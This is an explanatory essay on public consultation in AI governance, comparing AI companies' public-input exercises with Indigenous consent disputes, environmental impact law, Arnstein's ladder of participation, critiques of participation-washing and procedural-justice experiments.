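Some disputes over AI involve an identifiable Indigenous people, so free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) applies with little adjustment. *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new front to Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation's water, license challenge* (Walker, 2026) describes one such dispute, over Wonder Valley, a data center complex planned for northern Alberta. The province granted a license to take up to six million cubic meters of water a year from the Smoky River. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, whose members exercise treaty rights near the river, says that the province never consulted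 it and has asked a court to review the license. The company behind the project tried to block the challenge, lost in August, and appealed.

The judges will not need a theory of AI to resolve this dispute, because disputes about rivers are familiar. The case also shows how narrow the AI companies' own consultations are. The companies have asked people in many countries how a chatbot should talk, but a community beside a data center may care much more about the water.

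Language and culture are harder cases, because a company can copy a recording without entering anyone's land. The law already addresses part of this problem. Article 11 of the Declaration requires redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without free, prior and informed consent. According to the Expert Mechanism, the International Finance Corporation's standard also calls for consent when a project uses a people's cultural heritage, including their knowledge, for commercial purposes. Training a commercial model on a people's recorded stories looks very much like such a use.

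The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, applied the standard to data in its *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019). Under these principles, Indigenous peoples have collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent in the collection and use of their data. The principles do not bind anyone who has not adopted them, but they explicitly require consent for use as well as collection. A grandmother's agreement to let a linguist record her in 1975 would therefore not cover using the recording to build a speech model.

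Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. It built Māori speech recognition from recordings that its community contributed, and it licenses the data on terms meant to keep Māori in control of it. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model, Whisper, on audio from the internet, including more than a thousand hours of Māori speech. In *OpenAI's Whisper is Another Case Study in Colonisation* (2023), members of Te Hiku's team objected and asked who had given OpenAI the right to use those recordings.

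OpenAI could reply that the audio was public and that a model which understands Māori helps people who speak it. Some speakers would agree, and it may be unclear which institution can decide for a language whose speakers belong to many tribes. Still, a refusal here would affect other users very little. OpenAI could have left those hours out and released Whisper anyway, so Māori would have controlled the use of their language without controlling the release of the model. But OpenAI would have had to ask before training, because deleting a recording afterward does not remove what the model learned from it, and the company may have to retrain the model to honor a refusal.

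## What is consultation worth when a project is expected to go ahead? Lessons from environmental law

Most people who live near a planned highway or power station have no right to free, prior and informed consent. They usually have only a right to comment before the government decides, often when it already expects to approve the project. Environmental law has worked this way for more than fifty years, and courts have repeatedly decided when a consultation is so poor that the approval is unlawful.

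### From a proposal to a permit

An environmental impact assessment is a study of how a project would affect its surroundings. A public authority must consider the study before it permits the project. The United States pioneered the procedure with the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA), last amended in 2025. Most countries now have some version of the procedure.

A US federal agency begins by deciding how much study a proposal needs. It can skip the study if the proposal belongs to a category that normally does little harm. If significant effects are unlikely, or the agency can't tell, it writes an assessment of up to 75 pages. If it can reasonably foresee significant effects, it must write an environmental impact statement of up to 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal is extraordinarily complex.

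When an agency announces that it will write a full environmental impact statement, NEPA requires it to ask the public for comments on alternatives, impacts and relevant evidence. Traditionally, the agency also published a draft, took comments on it, and answered the main objections in the final version before deciding whether to approve the project. Opponents could then ask a court to set aside an approval if the statement was inadequate.

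Even if the agency intends to build, it must compare the proposal with alternatives, including the zero option of not going ahead, which US law calls the no-action alternative. But the agency writes the statement of the project's "purpose and need", which the alternatives have to meet. If the stated purpose of a railway is to carry more oil to refineries, a plan for using less oil does not count as an alternative. The remit of an AI company's consultation works in much the same way. A developer may write the impact statement for its own project, although the agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for it.

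### A ski resort and a herd of deer

In 1978, Methow Recreation applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The US Forest Service compared five options, from no action to a resort with 16 lifts for 10,500 skiers. It found that cars, fireplaces and wood stoves on private land nearby could push air quality below state standards even without the resort. Readers could therefore use the no-action option to see how much of the pollution the resort would add. An AI company that seriously considered not releasing a chatbot would similarly have to estimate what its competitors' chatbots would do anyway.

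The Forest Service circulated a draft in 1982. The state's game department replied that the valley's migratory deer herd, the largest in the state, might shrink by more than half. The Forest Service estimated a 15% loss. It printed both estimates and in 1984 decided to permit a resort for 8,200 skiers.

Opponents sued, and an appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a detailed plan for limiting the damage before it could issue a permit. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Under NEPA, an agency must discuss ways of reducing harm in reasonable detail, but it need not adopt any of them. The act prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could therefore lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd.

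This states very clearly the view that a decision-maker must listen and may then do what it planned. The Supreme Court still saw a point in the procedure, because it thought that having to study and publish the harm was almost certain to affect what agencies decide. In this case, the official who approved the permit also ordered measures to protect the air and the deer.

The opponents lost in court, but nobody ever built the resort. Years of review and litigation may have contributed, since a developer has to keep paying for a project during the delay. If courts enforce a right to comment, it can therefore work a little like a veto for people who can afford lawyers, even though the law doesn't give them one.

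### More deference and fewer drafts

Many people think this happens far too often, and the Supreme Court now largely agrees. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) describes the case that changed the law. A federal board had approved about 85 miles of railway in Utah to carry crude oil toward refineries. Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups objected that the board had not examined in detail the extra drilling or the pollution around Gulf Coast refineries. An appeals court agreed with them in 2023.

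In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight participating justices sided with the railway. Five of them held that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" about what to study, and that an agency may leave out the effects of separate projects even when it can foresee them. The other three reasoned more narrowly that the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of the oil it would carry, so it did not need to study what would happen to that oil.

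The narrower reason makes sense, since there is little point in consulting people about something the decider cannot change. But it would not excuse an AI company, which can hold back its own model over any effect that worries it.

The ruling also reduced the consequences of violating NEPA. An agency that breaks the law may have to redo its study, but a court can leave the approval in force in the meantime, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. The developer may therefore have laid much of the track before the agency has properly considered the objections.

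The detailed rules on public comment have also gone. They were in regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, first issued in 1978. When the Council asked the public about abolishing the regulations, it received about 108,385 submissions, according to its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). About 90,000 were form letters from organized campaigns, and the Council counted about 457 unique comments. It made the removal final in January 2026 without changes.

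The council removed the regulations because President Trump had revoked the 1977 order behind them, and it concluded that without the order it probably had no authority to bind other agencies. A good argument might refute that legal conclusion, though 90,000 letters could not do so by number alone, and the council did reply to the substantive arguments. Some commenters called the exercise meaningless because the removal was due to take effect 15 days after comments closed, and the council answered that the law had not required it to ask for comments.

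Each agency now sets its own procedures. At the Department of the Interior, which manages much of the country's public land, bureaus no longer have to seek comments or circulate drafts after the initial notice, according to WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026). The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, has sued the department over the lost opportunities to participate, according to the *Regulatory Tracker* from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* describes similar cuts at other agencies.

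In response to comments, the Department of the Interior (2026) added sections to its final rule that preserve a formal role for state, local and Tribal agencies with relevant expertise. Ordinary residents still lost most of their formal role in the process.

Kranz and Perls (2025) argue that agencies that cut public comment may face more lawsuits and other opposition, which could make reviews slower than before, although supporters of the changes hope that projects will move faster. This is plausible, because a resident who can no longer object to a draft may see a lawsuit as the only remaining way to object. But courts now defer more to agencies, so fewer of those lawsuits are likely to succeed.

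### While all options are open

European law is stricter about timing. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, covers most of Europe and parts of Central Asia, but not the United States. It gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and be heard in court.

Article 6 applies to projects such as power stations, refineries and large landfills. Governments must provide for public participation early, "when all options are open" (Article 6(4)). They must then take "due account" of the outcome of that participation (Article 6(8)) and publish the decision with their reasons (Article 6(9)). Under Article 9, members of the public with a sufficient interest can challenge the decision before a court or another independent body.

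Complaints about governments go to the convention's Compliance Committee. It has explained that the duty to take "due account" of public comments doesn't give the public a veto or require a government to accept every comment, but officials must seriously consider all of them. The committee has been tougher on governments that consult people after making the important choice.

In 2008, Slovakia's nuclear regulator approved changes needed to finish two reactors at Mochovce, which Czechoslovakia had begun building in the 1980s. It did not consult the public first. People could comment only later, before the reactors received permission to operate. The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee found that this was too late. Officials would still have had the formal power to refuse permission, but that was not enough if in practice they would hardly ever refuse it for a finished reactor.

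A case from the Netherlands is closer to the AI companies' practice. In 2006, the Dutch government agreed with the owners of the Borssele nuclear plant that it could run until the end of 2033, and a law later fixed that date. The public could comment on a subsequent change to the plant's license, but never had a chance to comment on whether the plant should run that long while that decision could still be changed. In 2018, the committee found that the Netherlands had therefore broken Article 6.

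If the convention applied to chatbots, a company that had already set a March launch could not satisfy it by asking a thousand people about political topics in February. But the company would not have to reopen the question of release in every consultation. The committee accepts that governments decide in stages, for example by settling whether a region needs a power station before discussing its chimneys, as long as the public can argue for the zero option at some stage before a commitment makes it unrealistic. An AI company could likewise consult first on whether to offer a companion chatbot for teenagers at all, and later on how it should talk.

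The committee can't cancel a permit, and it relies on governments to act on its findings. Borssele kept running.

### A broken promise about nuclear power

English courts can cancel decisions, and they judge whether a consultation was fair by the Gunning principles. These come from *R v. Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a dispute over a council's plans to close and merge schools. The authority must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently, allow adequate time for a response, and conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides.

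None of the principles gives anyone a veto. An authority does not always have to consult, but if it chooses to, it must do so properly. In 2014, for example, the UK Supreme Court ruled against Haringey, a London borough that had asked residents about its plan to cut help with their local taxes. The council had implied that the cut was unavoidable, when it could have raised taxes or drawn on its reserves. To respond sensibly, residents needed to know about those options and why the council had rejected them. The court declared the consultation unlawful but did not make the council repeat it, because by then that would have been disproportionate.

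The best-known case of this kind concerned nuclear power. In 2003, the British government published an energy policy with no plans for new nuclear plants and promised "the fullest public consultation" before any change to that policy. In January 2006, it published a consultation document on energy in general and gave people twelve weeks to respond. That July, it announced that new nuclear plants had a role to play, and Greenpeace challenged the decision in court.

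In *R (Greenpeace) v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* (2007), Justice Jeremy Sullivan ruled that "something has gone clearly and radically wrong" with the government's consultation on nuclear power. The consultation document read like a paper about which issues to examine, and it had no clear proposal for people to criticize. It contained very little about the cost of nuclear power, and the government published its important figures only after the consultation closed. The information on radioactive waste was misleading. The judge held that the government had broken its promise and acted unfairly, and he quashed the decision. He did not rule on whether Britain should build nuclear plants, which was not a question for a court.

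The prime minister, Tony Blair, said that the ruling would change the consultation but "won't affect the policy at all". The government consulted again from May to October 2007, this time with a clear proposal, a preliminary view in favor of it, and much more information about costs and waste. It also held events for about a thousand members of the public. Greenpeace pulled out, calling the consultation a sham, and a market research standards board later upheld a complaint that some of the material at the events could have led participants toward an answer. As Blair had predicted, the policy stayed the same, and in January 2008 the government decided to let energy companies build new nuclear plants.

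Greenpeace may have won only a delay. The Gunning principles require consultation to take place while proposals are still at a formative stage, but a court can examine only what ministers published and did, not how firmly they had made up their minds. After losing one case, a government can publish fair consultation documents and still reach the decision it always wanted.

However, the second consultation required the government to publish its cost estimates and reasons, which gave opponents in Parliament and elsewhere something to attack that they had lacked in 2006. And the unchanged decision does not show that officials ignored the public. Many people supported nuclear power because of climate change, and a government that listened carefully to both sides might reasonably have built the plants. Outsiders can't tell from the outcome alone whether the evidence persuaded the government or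 whether it never intended to listen.

### Does participation change what governments decide?

Comparing several hundred cases might answer that question, which a single case can't. Kochskämper and Newig presented an early version of a study that pooled 307 published case studies of environmental decisions. The final version, from 2023, covers 305 cases in 22 Western democracies. The researchers coded each case for how intensively participants and organizers communicated, how well the process represented different groups, and how much power participants had to shape the decision. They tested whether these features predicted stronger environmental protection in the resulting plan, agreement or permit.

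All three features made a difference, but power was the most consistent predictor. Intensive communication, for example, was associated with better nature conservation but not with better protection of human health from environmental harm.

A government that cares about the environment may be more willing both to share power with residents and to adopt strict rules, so shared power could appear to cause strict rules without doing so. The researchers therefore controlled for the agency's own goals. In the early version, this shrank most of the effects, but the effect of shared power remained.

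This is the best evidence in this area against consultation that leaves all the power with whoever runs it. It does not show that participants need a veto, since the researchers measured power by degree, and participants can shape a decision without being able to block it. The cases all come from processes that somebody chose to write about, and those that changed nothing may have attracted less interest. The outcome measured was environmental protection, not whether participants got what they wanted. Participants' views of the environment strongly predicted the result, so giving more power to people who wanted a factory more than a wetland might well have led to weaker protection.

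For AI the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three governments that had asked the public about AI policy:

| Government | Subject | Time to comment | Comments | Evidence of how officials used them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Models with openly available weights | About five weeks in 2024 | 326 | None beyond general statements |
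| Colombia | A national plan for ethical AI | Just over a week in 2024 | 73 | Officials said comments had improved the plan, without identifying changes |
| Australia | Safe and responsible AI | Two months in 2023 | 510, plus a dozen public and stakeholder events | A published reply linking concerns to planned measures |

Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed and kept the draft's structure and content. When Aaronson and Moreno asked what had happened to the comments, the ministry replied that its staff had carefully analyzed them and incorporated the relevant ones, but no one outside the ministry can check this claim.

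The American consultation is especially relevant because it was partly about deployment, specifically whether developers should release the weights of powerful models. The call for comments had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, which would discourage most people without a professional interest. Anonymous commenters strongly favored open models, and the agency later recommended against restricting such models for the time being. The commenters may have persuaded the agency, or it may already have agreed with them. The agency did not explain in its report how the comments affected its advice.

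Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which linked particular submissions to its plans and set up a temporary expert group after people had asked for specialized oversight. They also criticized all three for hearing from far less than 1% of the population, but a small representative sample can reveal public opinion better than a large number of volunteers. Their criticism of the missing replies is stronger, because people who hear nothing back can't know whether anyone read what they wrote.

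### Do AI companies have to answer to anyone?

The environmental consultations were enforceable because someone other than the decision-maker could check them. In Washington State, the game department's warning went into the Forest Service's published study, where a judge could read it. In London, Justice Sullivan could compare the government's promise with what it had done. When objections are on record, a court can also reject reasons that ignore an important objection.

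AI companies have no such duties when they write a behavior document or release a model. The Gunning principles come from public law, which governs public authorities and generally does not apply to private companies writing rules for their own products.

OpenAI gave reasons for not adopting some proposals from its 2025 survey, but participants could not have required it to do so and had nowhere to challenge the reasons. OpenAI's 2023 statement about piloting public input on deployment was vaguer than the British government's promise of "the fullest public consultation", and a court might not have enforced it even if a ministry had made it. But Greenpeace could at least go to court over the government's promise. Consumer protection law might apply to a company that lied to customers about having consulted the public, but it would not require the company to consult anyone.

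The nearest equivalent is probably the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires a company to assess the impact of any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The company must also seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". Regulators can enforce these duties and order a company to stop processing the data, which sometimes gives them real power over a release. In 2023, OpenAI temporarily withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after the country's regulator used this power. But the duty to seek views covers the processing of personal data, not how a chatbot should discuss abortion. The company initially decides when consultation is appropriate, and the regulation does not require it to publish the responses.

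Environmental law applies directly to AI companies when they need permits for data centers or power plants. Neighbors may then have a legal right to object to turbine noise, but they have no similar right to comment on the model the company trains there.

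## When does consultation become participation-washing?

A judge won't overturn an AI company's decision to release a model because the company consulted people badly, but the company risks criticism. Critics often accuse it of participation-washing, which means presenting a process as participation to gain credit for it while participants have little or no influence. People can make this charge against almost any consultation without a veto if they interpret "little influence" loosely enough. The complaint is much older than chatbots, and its history helps show when it is fair.

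### Arnstein's ladder

In the 1960s, several US federal programs against urban poverty were supposed to involve poor residents in planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on the subject, thought most of this involvement was a pretense. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she argued that participation means "citizen power" and ranked eight forms of it by how much power they gave the people she called the have-nots.

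| Rung | Arnstein's category | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents govern and manage a program |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto, on a particular plan |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few residents join a board, but officials can outvote or overrule them |
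| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell residents about plans, often too late to change them |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials treat residents' attitudes as the problem and try to cure them |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Residents sit on rubber-stamp committees that officials use for publicity |

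Arnstein accepted that asking for opinions can be a legitimate step toward fuller participation. But she considered consultation "a sham" if officials offer nothing more, because residents have no assurance that anyone will take their ideas into account.

Arnstein was especially critical of surveys. Poor mothers kept telling surveyors that they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them didn't know their options, and they assumed that if they asked for something small, they might get it. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. A company that asks people to choose among four chatbot answers has the same problem. It can record their choices perfectly and still not learn what they would have asked for if it had offered more.

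Most AI companies' public consultations are on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. OpenAI's expert council on well-being would be on the fifth, though its members are not the "have-nots" Arnstein was writing about.

### From aid projects to machine learning

Aid agencies later adopted participation because Western experts had been designing projects for poor countries with little idea of what people there wanted. By 2001 it was standard practice. *Participation* (Cooke and Kothari, 2001) collected essays by social scientists and development specialists who thought it could lead to an "unjust and illegitimate exercise of power".

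*Tyranny/Transformation* (Christens and Speer, 2006) summarized the book's criticisms. Agencies and funders kept control of the important decisions while using the language of participation. Public meetings reproduced local inequalities because speaking against powerful neighbors was risky. And participation had become so widely accepted that agencies hardly considered other methods. Some villagers, however, learned what the planners wanted to hear and used it to get jobs or money.

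Sloane, Moss and colleagues brought the charge to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), which warned the field against participation-washing and distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

Participation as work covers everything people do that makes AI systems function. For example, photographers posted pictures online, researchers gathered millions of them into the ImageNet dataset, and low-paid online workers labeled them. People who classify photos to prove they are human do similar work. Developers get data and labor from all these people, often without asking or paying them.

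Participation as consultation means short projects in which developers ask people for their views, as in the example of a thousand people advising a company for a weekend. The developer learns from the participants what they need, and may also gain a reputation for having asked. Sloane and colleagues noted that when cities require workshops before granting a building permit, the workshops can become performances whose results the experts ignore.

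Participation as justice means a long partnership in which a community and the developers design the system together and both benefit. A genuine partnership extracts less from people, but a company can also just use the language of partnership and take credit for a relationship that doesn't exist. Sloane and colleagues doubted that companies could do much better than this. A product makes money by spreading to new places at little extra cost, while a partnership takes new work in each place.

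*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces participation-washing back to the British empire. In the 1920s, colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs and cited the chiefs' participation as evidence that colonial rule was legitimate. The comparison is harsh on a company that runs surveys, since the empire could punish people who refused to cooperate.

People can control a project without controlling how others use its results. In a community called Masakhane, more than 400 volunteers from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. They defined the research together, voted on meeting agendas and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 languages. This put them near the top of Arnstein's ladder of participation, yet a company could still use the results they shared to improve its products without giving anything back.

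### What researchers found inside AI projects

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), the best-known count of participatory practice, Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them.

All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, for example how the system explained its outputs. Only eight let them contribute to the model itself, such as what information it used or how it distinguished between two categories. Eight involved participants in order to shape the system's scope or purpose. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

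No project that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants rule out AI. But they had searched for papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have produced one. The interviews are better evidence. Researchers said they could often discuss with participants only how to deploy AI, not whether to. One admitted that "participatory" might mean two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing.

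Those were research projects, many of them small. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues studied commercial AI labs, interviewing nine people who worked in the industry and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They concluded that participation gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs. It was expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and staff had to justify it in terms of revenue.

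One interviewee in a study by Groves and colleagues recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The interviewee also described how a company could talk to some Black people, hear that a product was fine, and decide that it was being fair. These are the clearest reports of participation-washing in this literature. But the study got its 12 interviews from 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted already cared about the subject, so it shows that such things happened but not how often.

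It is also out of date in one respect. The interviewees said that labs had no incentive to publish their participatory work and might see their methods as intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published and advertised methods and data from large consultations. Outsiders can now check more of what happened, but the companies can also gain more credit for consulting the public.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the older problems remain. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined 37 projects and interviewed five researchers. They found that AI researchers usually recruited participants themselves, mostly from a system's users and the workers who produced its data, and that many papers didn't explain how. *The Right to AI* (2025) discusses nine participatory projects and finds that many shared knowledge more than they shared power. Some participants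 still came to trust the algorithms' decision-making more, and a company might value that trust more than their advice.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gives a more hopeful picture. In its catalog of 131 projects, people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in developing or training the model. In the 2023 review, by contrast, hardly anyone had influenced a system's purpose. But Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work. The catalog therefore shows that people can help decide what an AI system is for, but it doesn't show that empty participation has become rarer. *The urban right to AI* (2026) still places many initiatives in the tokenistic middle of Arnstein's ladder, including user surveys and one-off consultations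 that give participants no enforceable right to influence anything.

### Why general-purpose models make participation harder

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models trained for no particular task that people can adapt to many uses. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) argued that these models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much the people they affect can shape them.

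They rated several methods on a scale from Delgado and colleagues, which runs from consulting people, through including them and collaborating with them, to letting them own the process. Anthropic's 2023 experiment and many of the OpenAI-funded projects counted as inclusion in their goals and choice of participants, but only as consultation in what was at stake. Participants had no guarantee that their input would change the model, and no say in whether or how to deploy it.

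Suresh and colleagues blamed this partly on corporate control. A company exists mainly to serve its shareholders, and a partnership with an advocacy group could expose it to public criticism or regulation. But they thought some of the problem would remain even if a university or a government owned the model, because people know most about particular places and a foundation model is meant for use everywhere. A high school teacher could say a lot about an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she may have little useful to say about whether a model should put being respectful above conveying clear intentions. The concrete answers that OpenAI showed people in 2025 partly avoided this difficulty, but they still weren't tied to a particular classroom, pupil or set of school rules.

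Suresh and colleagues would therefore add participation closer to where people use the model. In one of their hypothetical cases, patient organizations collect speech in different dialects and accents, and use it to improve and audit a shared system for transcribing medical appointments. Patients and staff at a clinic then decide whether they want the system, and the clinic can refuse it without keeping it from anyone else.

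This works less well for a chatbot that people use directly. If ChatGPT describes a candidate unfairly to voters, the candidate has no institution, such as a clinic or school, through which to refuse it. Even the clinic can only accept or reject a system, and someone else controls the underlying model.

### Three different accusations

Critics who call a consultation participation-washing may mean that participants had no influence, that the organizer misrepresented their influence, or that the process displaced stronger demands. Each claim can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

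A critic who claims that participants had no influence has to show what the organizer would have done without them. The outcome alone can't show that, as in the case of Britain's nuclear plants. The best evidence is a draft from before the consultation, together with the comments, the final version and the reasons for any changes.

In Denver, for instance, city planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare check. The planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. Arnstein told this story under the heading of consultation, so even by her account, people without a veto can change a plan.

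Few AI projects make it easy to trace how public input changed a system. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) finds that AI governance frameworks rarely include a way to bind community input to changes in a system, and proposes a "Participation Ledger" that would record the input and its influence over time. If OpenAI had kept a public one, readers could see which sentences of the Model Spec came from its survey. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic each made some changes and credited the public for them, so it is false that the public had no influence on model behavior at either company. However, neither company's survey asked about releasing models.

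To show misrepresentation, a critic has to compare what the organizer told people with what it knew or intended. In New Haven, officials had already written a grant proposal when they met 300 residents, many of them hostile. The residents asked why they had not helped to write it. The director told them the meeting itself was an example of "participation in planning", then called for a show of hands on each part of the proposal, such as a health clinic. He misled them about their role, however good an idea the clinic was. Names can mislead too, as when many cities created citizens' "policy boards" that had little or no power over policy.

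OpenAI called its 2023 grants "Democratic inputs to AI". Readers of the announcement knew the results would not bind the company, but people who saw only the title may not have. That same year, Anthropic truthfully told its participants that their rules would train a chatbot, but some may have expected that to be the chatbot Anthropic sells. Companies could check for such misunderstandings fairly easily by asking participants afterward what they thought would happen to their answers.

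Displacement is the hardest accusation to prove, because it concerns what people would have demanded if nobody had consulted them. A critic might find a campaign group that dropped its call for a law after a company invited it onto a panel, or a legislator who cited a company's consultation as a reason not to regulate. Delgado et al. and Groves et al. mostly interviewed people who run or study participation, who are unlikely to know what would have happened without it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the companies' potential opponents.

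Arnstein's own evidence suggests that sham participation can also provoke people to demand and win real power. In about 15 of the first 75 cities in Model Cities, a federal program for poor neighborhoods, residents gained a significant share of power. In all but one of those cities, they got it by making angry demands after earlier sham participation had enraged them. New Haven's residents later won the power to prepare the city's whole plan, along with $110,000 of its $117,000 planning grant. But in some of the other 60 or so cities, sham participation may have led residents to give up, which would have left less of a record.

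An honest and influential consultation could also weaken demands for stronger public control. Suppose a company takes the public's advice on how its AI should handle political topics, people like the result, and support for regulation falls. Anyone who thinks the public needs a veto will see this as a loss. But if the company fixed what bothered people, it is harder to say what they have lost, unless they had a right to more control whether or not they wanted it.

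### What defenders of consultation reply

One reply is that a company deceives nobody if it honestly describes how little influence participants will have. It can tell them that it will read their advice, may change some rules, and has already decided to launch in March. Samuel Hickey and Giles Mohan, who edited a 2004 response to Cooke and Kothari, recommended something similar for aid. According to Christens and Speer, Hickey and Mohan wanted many projects to make more modest claims, which would avoid many of the criticisms.

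This is a good answer to the accusation of misrepresentation, but not to Arnstein's objection that consultation gives people no assurance of being heard. An honest company has told people that they lack this assurance, but they still lack it. Whether that wrongs them depends on whether they were entitled to it, and calling the process a sham doesn't settle that question.

Defenders also say early trials build capacity. Birhane and colleagues agree that participation can give people skills, connections and a sense of their own power, and that these benefits are real though hard to measure. Companies have to learn too, since staff at the commercial labs told Groves and colleagues that they lacked the training for this work. OpenAI's progress from grants to pilot studies to a survey that changed the Model Spec supports the argument.

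But most of that capacity belongs to the company. People who answer one survey don't learn much about governing AI, and OpenAI has become better at consulting them about behavior without giving them any say over release. If Abiri is right that Anthropic's 2026 constitution used none of the lessons of its 2023 experiment, the experiment didn't build much capacity at Anthropic either. A company can reasonably call its first consultation a trial, but that excuse gets weaker with each later consultation that gives participants no more power.

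The most fundamental reply is that Arnstein was wrong to treat more citizen control as always better. Delgado and colleagues used a similar scale but said that full ownership by participants is not the right goal for every project. One reason, from the critics of development aid, is that handing a decision to a village may in practice hand it to the most powerful people there. Arnstein herself listed several such objections, including that community control can be costly and inefficient and can empower new opportunists, and said they were "not to be taken lightly".

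Arnstein's case for control was strongest for programs like Model Cities, which was meant to serve particular neighborhoods whose residents could organize. In Philadelphia, the residents' organization won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and the city's planners could not send a plan to the council until they had negotiated any differences with it. The thousand people in the AI company's weekend consultation don't represent a neighborhood in this way. If the company gave them full control of its chatbot, they would be on the top rung of Arnstein's ladder, but everyone else would still be governed by a small group they hadn't elected.

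Birhane and colleagues would leave matters of major public concern to democratic institutions. Daniel Patrick Moynihan made a similar argument in Arnstein's time, saying that city councils already represented the community. Arnstein answered with Adam Walinsky's description of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor part of New York with 450,000 people and one high school. The area received no urban renewal money in the program's first 15 years, and it got its first member of Congress in 1968, only after a lawsuit. Elected governments had neglected its residents all that time.

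## Do people accept decisions they could comment on but not stop?

Psychologists have studied how people react to decisions they can comment on but not control since the 1970s. People tend to rate a decision as fairer if they had a say in it, even if they had no control over it, and they often resent this arrangement less than many critics of participation-washing assume. But in some experiments, people who were asked for their views and then ignored ended up angrier than people who were never asked.

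### A say that comes too late

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied how people want courts to settle their disputes. They distinguished control over the process, such as presenting your own evidence, from control over the decision. Their participants often wanted to control the process but were content to let a judge decide the verdict. A veto gives people some control over the decision, while consultation gives them at most some control over the process.

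Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted to present their case mainly because it might affect the verdict. If so, people should not value having a say once the decision can't change. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task and a goal for how much of it to complete. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some could comment only afterward, when it was too late to change it, and the rest had no say.

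Students who commented before the decision rated the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterward still rated it fairer than did those who had no say. Feeling in control explained only part of the benefit of having a say. People apparently also like being heard for its own sake, perhaps because it shows that the person in charge respects them.

This is the best experimental support for consultation without a veto. It suggests that a company that has already fixed a March launch would still seem fairer if it let people object to the date. However, the students had little at stake, and the experimenter did not profit from giving them a harder goal, whereas an AI company makes money from a launch.

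### When asking makes people angrier

In 1979, the psychologist Robert Folger and his co-authors found in research on unfair pay that participants who could give their opinion, and then learned that a peer also thought the pay was unfair, resented it more than people who had no say. They called this the "frustration effect".

Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, describe a simple experiment on this question by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse. One person divided $20 between himself and a participant. Participants believed that he had been given this role by chance, but he was working with the researchers and always kept $17. Half of the participants could say something to him before he divided the money. They thought he was less fair, and were less satisfied with their $3, than those who had to stay silent.

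Everyone in this game got the same money, so the difference came from having spoken. Someone who has asked for an even split knows that the other person heard the request and kept the money anyway, while someone who says nothing can suppose that the other person never thought about fairness.

In a study published in 2012, researchers surveyed staff at a Dutch healthcare institution about "pseudo voice", which means asking for employees' views with no intention of considering them. Of the 325 employees invited, 137 replied. The more they thought their manager ignored their input, the weaker the link between having a chance to speak up and doing so. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams.

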